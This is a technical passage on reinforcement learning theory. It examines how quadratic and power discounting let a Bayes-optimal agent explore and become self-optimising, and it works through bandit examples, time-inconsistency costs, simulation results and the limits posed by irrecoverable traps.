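Consider an explorer who ignores everything it has seen before step k. It acts at random for a while, estimates the rules of the environment from the results, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. While it acts at random it may lose all the reward available, but the loss can't be greater than the share of the remaining weight that falls on those steps. For 30 steps of exploration, the shares are:

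| Age at the start | Quadratic discount | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 78.5% |
| 100 | 23.1% | 78.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 78.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 78.5% |

Thirty steps may not be enough to learn the environment. But under the quadratic discount, any fixed number of steps eventually accounts for only a small share of the remaining discounted reward, so the agent can explore for longer as it ages. If the number of exploration steps grows slowly enough, the share of reward lost to exploring and the errors in the estimates both shrink to zero.

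Hutter works out a good balance between exploring and exploiting for an agent with a known lifespan of m steps and no discount. The agent explores for about m^(2/3) steps, a fraction m^(−1/3) of its life. The errors shrink as the inverse square root of the number of observations, so they are also proportional to m^(−1/3). With a lifespan of one million steps, the agent explores for about 10,000 steps, or 1% of its life.

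But the constants in this argument can be enormous. Suppose a process has ten states and two actions, and every possible move has probability at least 0.1. The proof guarantees only that random actions reach a given state within nine steps with probability at least 0.05^9, or about one in 500 billion. Most processes are much easier to explore, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes.

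### The truth keeps some of the posterior

The Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected discounted reward rather than setting out to explore like this. The second half of the proof compares how far the agent and the explorer each fall short of the best possible normalised value in each candidate environment.

1. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value under the current posterior, so its average gap is no larger than the explorer's.
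2. No gap is negative. The gap in the true environment, multiplied by the posterior probability of that environment, is therefore no larger than the average gap.
3. So the Bayes-optimal policy's gap in the true environment is at most the explorer's average gap divided by the posterior probability of the truth.

The explorer's average gap tends to zero. The bound is useful only if the posterior probability of the true environment does not also tend to zero, and it almost never does. The ratio of the true environment's prior probability to its posterior probability is never negative, and whatever the history so far, its expected value after the next observation is no higher than its present value. Such a ratio converges to a finite number with probability one, so the posterior probability stays above some positive level. A standard inequality for such ratios also implies that the chance of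 the posterior probability ever falling to a hundredth of the prior is at most 1%.

In the worked bandit, suppose the count of successes minus failures is −3, so the probability that B is good is 1/65. The explorer pulls B 30 times and then keeps whichever arm looks better. At age 1,000 under the quadratic discount, the Bayes-optimal player's gap if B is good is at most 0.56. Staying on A gives a gap of only 0.3, so the bound doesn't rule it out. At age 100,000 the bound is 0.007, so a player with this posterior can't have settled on A. With γ = 0.95 the bound is about 15 at every age.

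### The return to the abandoned arm

After a player leaves B, the player's posterior for B stays the same while the player's quadratic horizon grows, so testing B again eventually becomes worthwhile. A rough calculation gives the age at which this happens.

Suppose the player left at a count of −m, when the odds that B is good were 1 to 4^m. At step s, it considers pulling B until the count falls once more. If B is bad, this takes 1.67 pulls on average and costs about 0.5 in reward, all of it close to step s, where the weight is about 1/s². If B is good, there is a three-in-four chance that the count never falls that far. The player then earns 0.3 more per step from step s onwards, and the weight of all those steps is 1/s. Treating the small odds as a probability, the test adds about

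0.225 × 4^(−m)/s − 0.5/s²

to the discounted reward. This is positive once s is above 2.2 × 4^m, so a plan that never returns to B can't be the best one. The expression is largest at about s = 4.4 × 4^m. The player does better to wait until then, because the cost of the test carries less weight at a later date.

| Count on leaving B | Probability that B is good | Estimated age at the next test |
|---|---|---|
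| −1 | 1/5 | 18 |
| −2 | 1/17 | 71 |
| −3 | 1/65 | 280 |
| −4 | 1/257 | 1,100 |
| −5 | 1/1,025 | 4,600 |

These ages are estimates. They leave out the value of further tests after a failed one, and the approximations are poor in the first row. The growth with 4^m is more reliable than the factor of 4.4.

If B is bad, each failed test lowers the count by one, so the next test comes when the player is about four times as old. By step one million the player has pulled B about 15 times and lost about 4.5 in reward. This player behaves much like the one described earlier, who tests B at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, but here the tests follow from maximising discounted reward rather than from an added rule.

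If B is good, the player can be away from it at step k only if the count has fallen so low that the next test has not yet come. By the estimate above, the chance of this is at most about 4.4/k, which is 0.4% at step 1,000 and keeps shrinking as k grows. With γ = 0.99, the chance stays at 1.6%.

The quadratic player doesn't change its mind when it goes back to B. It already intends to return when it leaves.

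### Regular discounts

Not every non-geometric discount has this effect. Hutter notes that Berry and Fristedt had analysed general discounts for bandits, but only "regular" ones. Regularity is the condition given with the worked bandit, under which a player who switches to a known arm never leaves it. We can also write it as

Γ_(k+2)/Γ_(k+1) ≤ Γ_(k+1)/Γ_k.

The right-hand side is the share of the weight that remains after one more step, so under a regular discount this share never rises with age. The horizon can stay the same, as with geometric weights, or shrink, as with an agent that has a known final step, but it can't grow. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore isn't self-optimising under these discounts either. A regular discount makes the bandit easy to solve, because the player switches only once, but it also prevents the player from correcting a mistake.

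### What the remedy costs

Two of the drawbacks came up earlier. The best action generally depends on the agent's age as well as the state, and following the Gittins index is generally no longer optimal in bandits.

A young quadratic agent is very short-sighted. At step 1 the next reward has half the total weight, so the agent prefers a reward of 1 followed by nothing to a reward of 0.4 at every step. An agent with γ = 0.95 would choose the 0.4 at every step, at any age.

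A designer can reduce this problem by counting the agent's first step as a later one. In the single-reward example, an agent whose first step counts as step 1,000 waits for its 23rd step and collects 0.957 instead of one half. But the designer then has to choose the number 1,000, which is the kind of time scale the power discount was supposed to make unnecessary. This choice matters less than the choice of γ because its effect fades as the agent ages.

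Unlike geometric discounting, the quadratic discount requires someone to decide when the agent's life began. It depends less on the unit of time than geometric discounting does, because half of the remaining weight falls before the agent's age doubles, whether we count in seconds or in days. If an operator copies an agent and resets the copy's clock to 1, the copy knows everything the original knew but looks only one step ahead.

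Agents of different ages can also disagree about the same choice. Suppose two agents each have a single chance to give up an income of 0.1, wait 450 steps, and then receive an income of 1. The agent of age 10 refuses because waiting has a normalised value of 0.02 for it, while the agent of age 1,000 accepts because its value is 0.69.

The starting date isn't arbitrary if the weights describe an agent that is unsure of its chance of surviving, as in the earlier example, because the agent's age is then evidence about how much longer it will survive. Age isn't evidence of this when the designer uses the discount only to make learning succeed.

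### A simulated agent with a growing horizon

Lamont and colleagues also tried a power discount, which weights the reward at step k by k^(−1.01), in their task where the agent chooses between a reward of 4 at every step and 1,000 after six moves. This time the agent searched seven steps ahead, just far enough to include the large reward.

For about the first 100 steps, the agent collected only rewards of 4. It then alternated between the small reward and the 1,000, with shorter and shorter stretches at the small one, and by the end of the 200 steps it was always going for the 1,000. It earned 15,412 in total, a little under half of what the far-sighted geometric agents earned. It never departed from the plan it had made one step earlier. Lamont and colleagues take the shift to the larger reward as a demonstration of a growing horizon.

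The discount can't explain the agent's behavior in the first 100 steps, though. With an exponent of 1.01, the formula in the table gives an effective horizon of about 10^30 times the agent's age, so the agent was far-sighted from the start. At step 1, the reward of 1,000 on the sixth move has a weight of 0.16 and is worth 164, while six rewards of 4 are worth less than 10 together. An agent that calculated exactly would have gone for the large reward immediately, so the search is the more likely cause. But the relative weight of a reward five steps away rises from 0.16 at step 1 to 0.95 at step 100, which may have made the better plan easier for the search to find.

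They also tested hyperbolic discounts with the weight 1/(1 + κd) for a reward d steps away. The agent was far-sighted for κ below 1.8 and short-sighted from 1.8 upwards. (The full paper reverses these ranges, but Lamont and colleagues have them right in the published abstract.) At exactly 1.8, the agent planned at each of the 200 steps to take one more 4 and then leave for the 1,000, and it never left. An inconsistent discount can cause this kind of procrastination. But at κ = 1.8 the 1,000 is worth 100 at the start, compared with about 8 for six rewards of 4, so here too an exact agent would have left at once.

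The simulations show consistent plans under a power discount, but they don't test Hutter's theorem. The simulated agent already knows its environment, so it has nothing to learn and no abandoned arm to return to.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The theorem assumes that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Hutter himself points out that the real world isn't like this, and gives the loss of an arm as an example.

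Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. Behind one it receives 1 at every step forever, behind the other it receives nothing, and it has no evidence about which is which. An agent that guesses gets half as much on average as one that knows the right door, whatever the discount. The version of the self-optimising standard that uses average reward over a whole lifespan counts this loss, but the version for discounted agents doesn't, because no agent could do better once it is behind the wrong door.

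The possibility of a trap can also stop the agent from exploring at all. Suppose a player who has never tried B gives a probability of 1/65 to B being good and 1% to the first pull wrecking the machine, which would end all rewards. Otherwise B is bad. Even if a single pull revealed everything, the player would expect to gain at most 0.3/65, or 0.0046, in normalised value, and to lose 0.005 from the risk of a wreck. Both numbers are measured relative to all remaining rewards, so the comparison doesn't change as the player ages. The player never tries B, and if B is good and harmless, the gap stays at 0.3. The first half of Hutter's proof fails here because the loss from a test is no longer confined to the steps the test takes.

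*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives more general limits on what a discount can do. It studies agents that should learn to solve arbitrary problems, and defines two standards for them. The strong standard requires the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value to converge to zero, and the paper proves that no agent can meet it. The weak standard requires only that the average gap over time converge to zero. Under certain discounts, some agent meets the weak standard, but no computer could run that agent.

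Changing the policy instead of the discount helps in smaller classes of environments. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable environment that its evidence allows, so it has a reason to test an arm that may be good. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves that such agents eventually perform optimally in any finite or compact class of environments. For deterministic environments, it also gives an upper bound on the number of steps at which the agent falls short of optimal by more than a given amount.

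An agent that falls into a trap cannot regain the lost reward through optimism, a longer horizon or Thompson sampling. Leike has to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes to show that, under Thompson sampling, its total loss of reward grows more slowly than its age.
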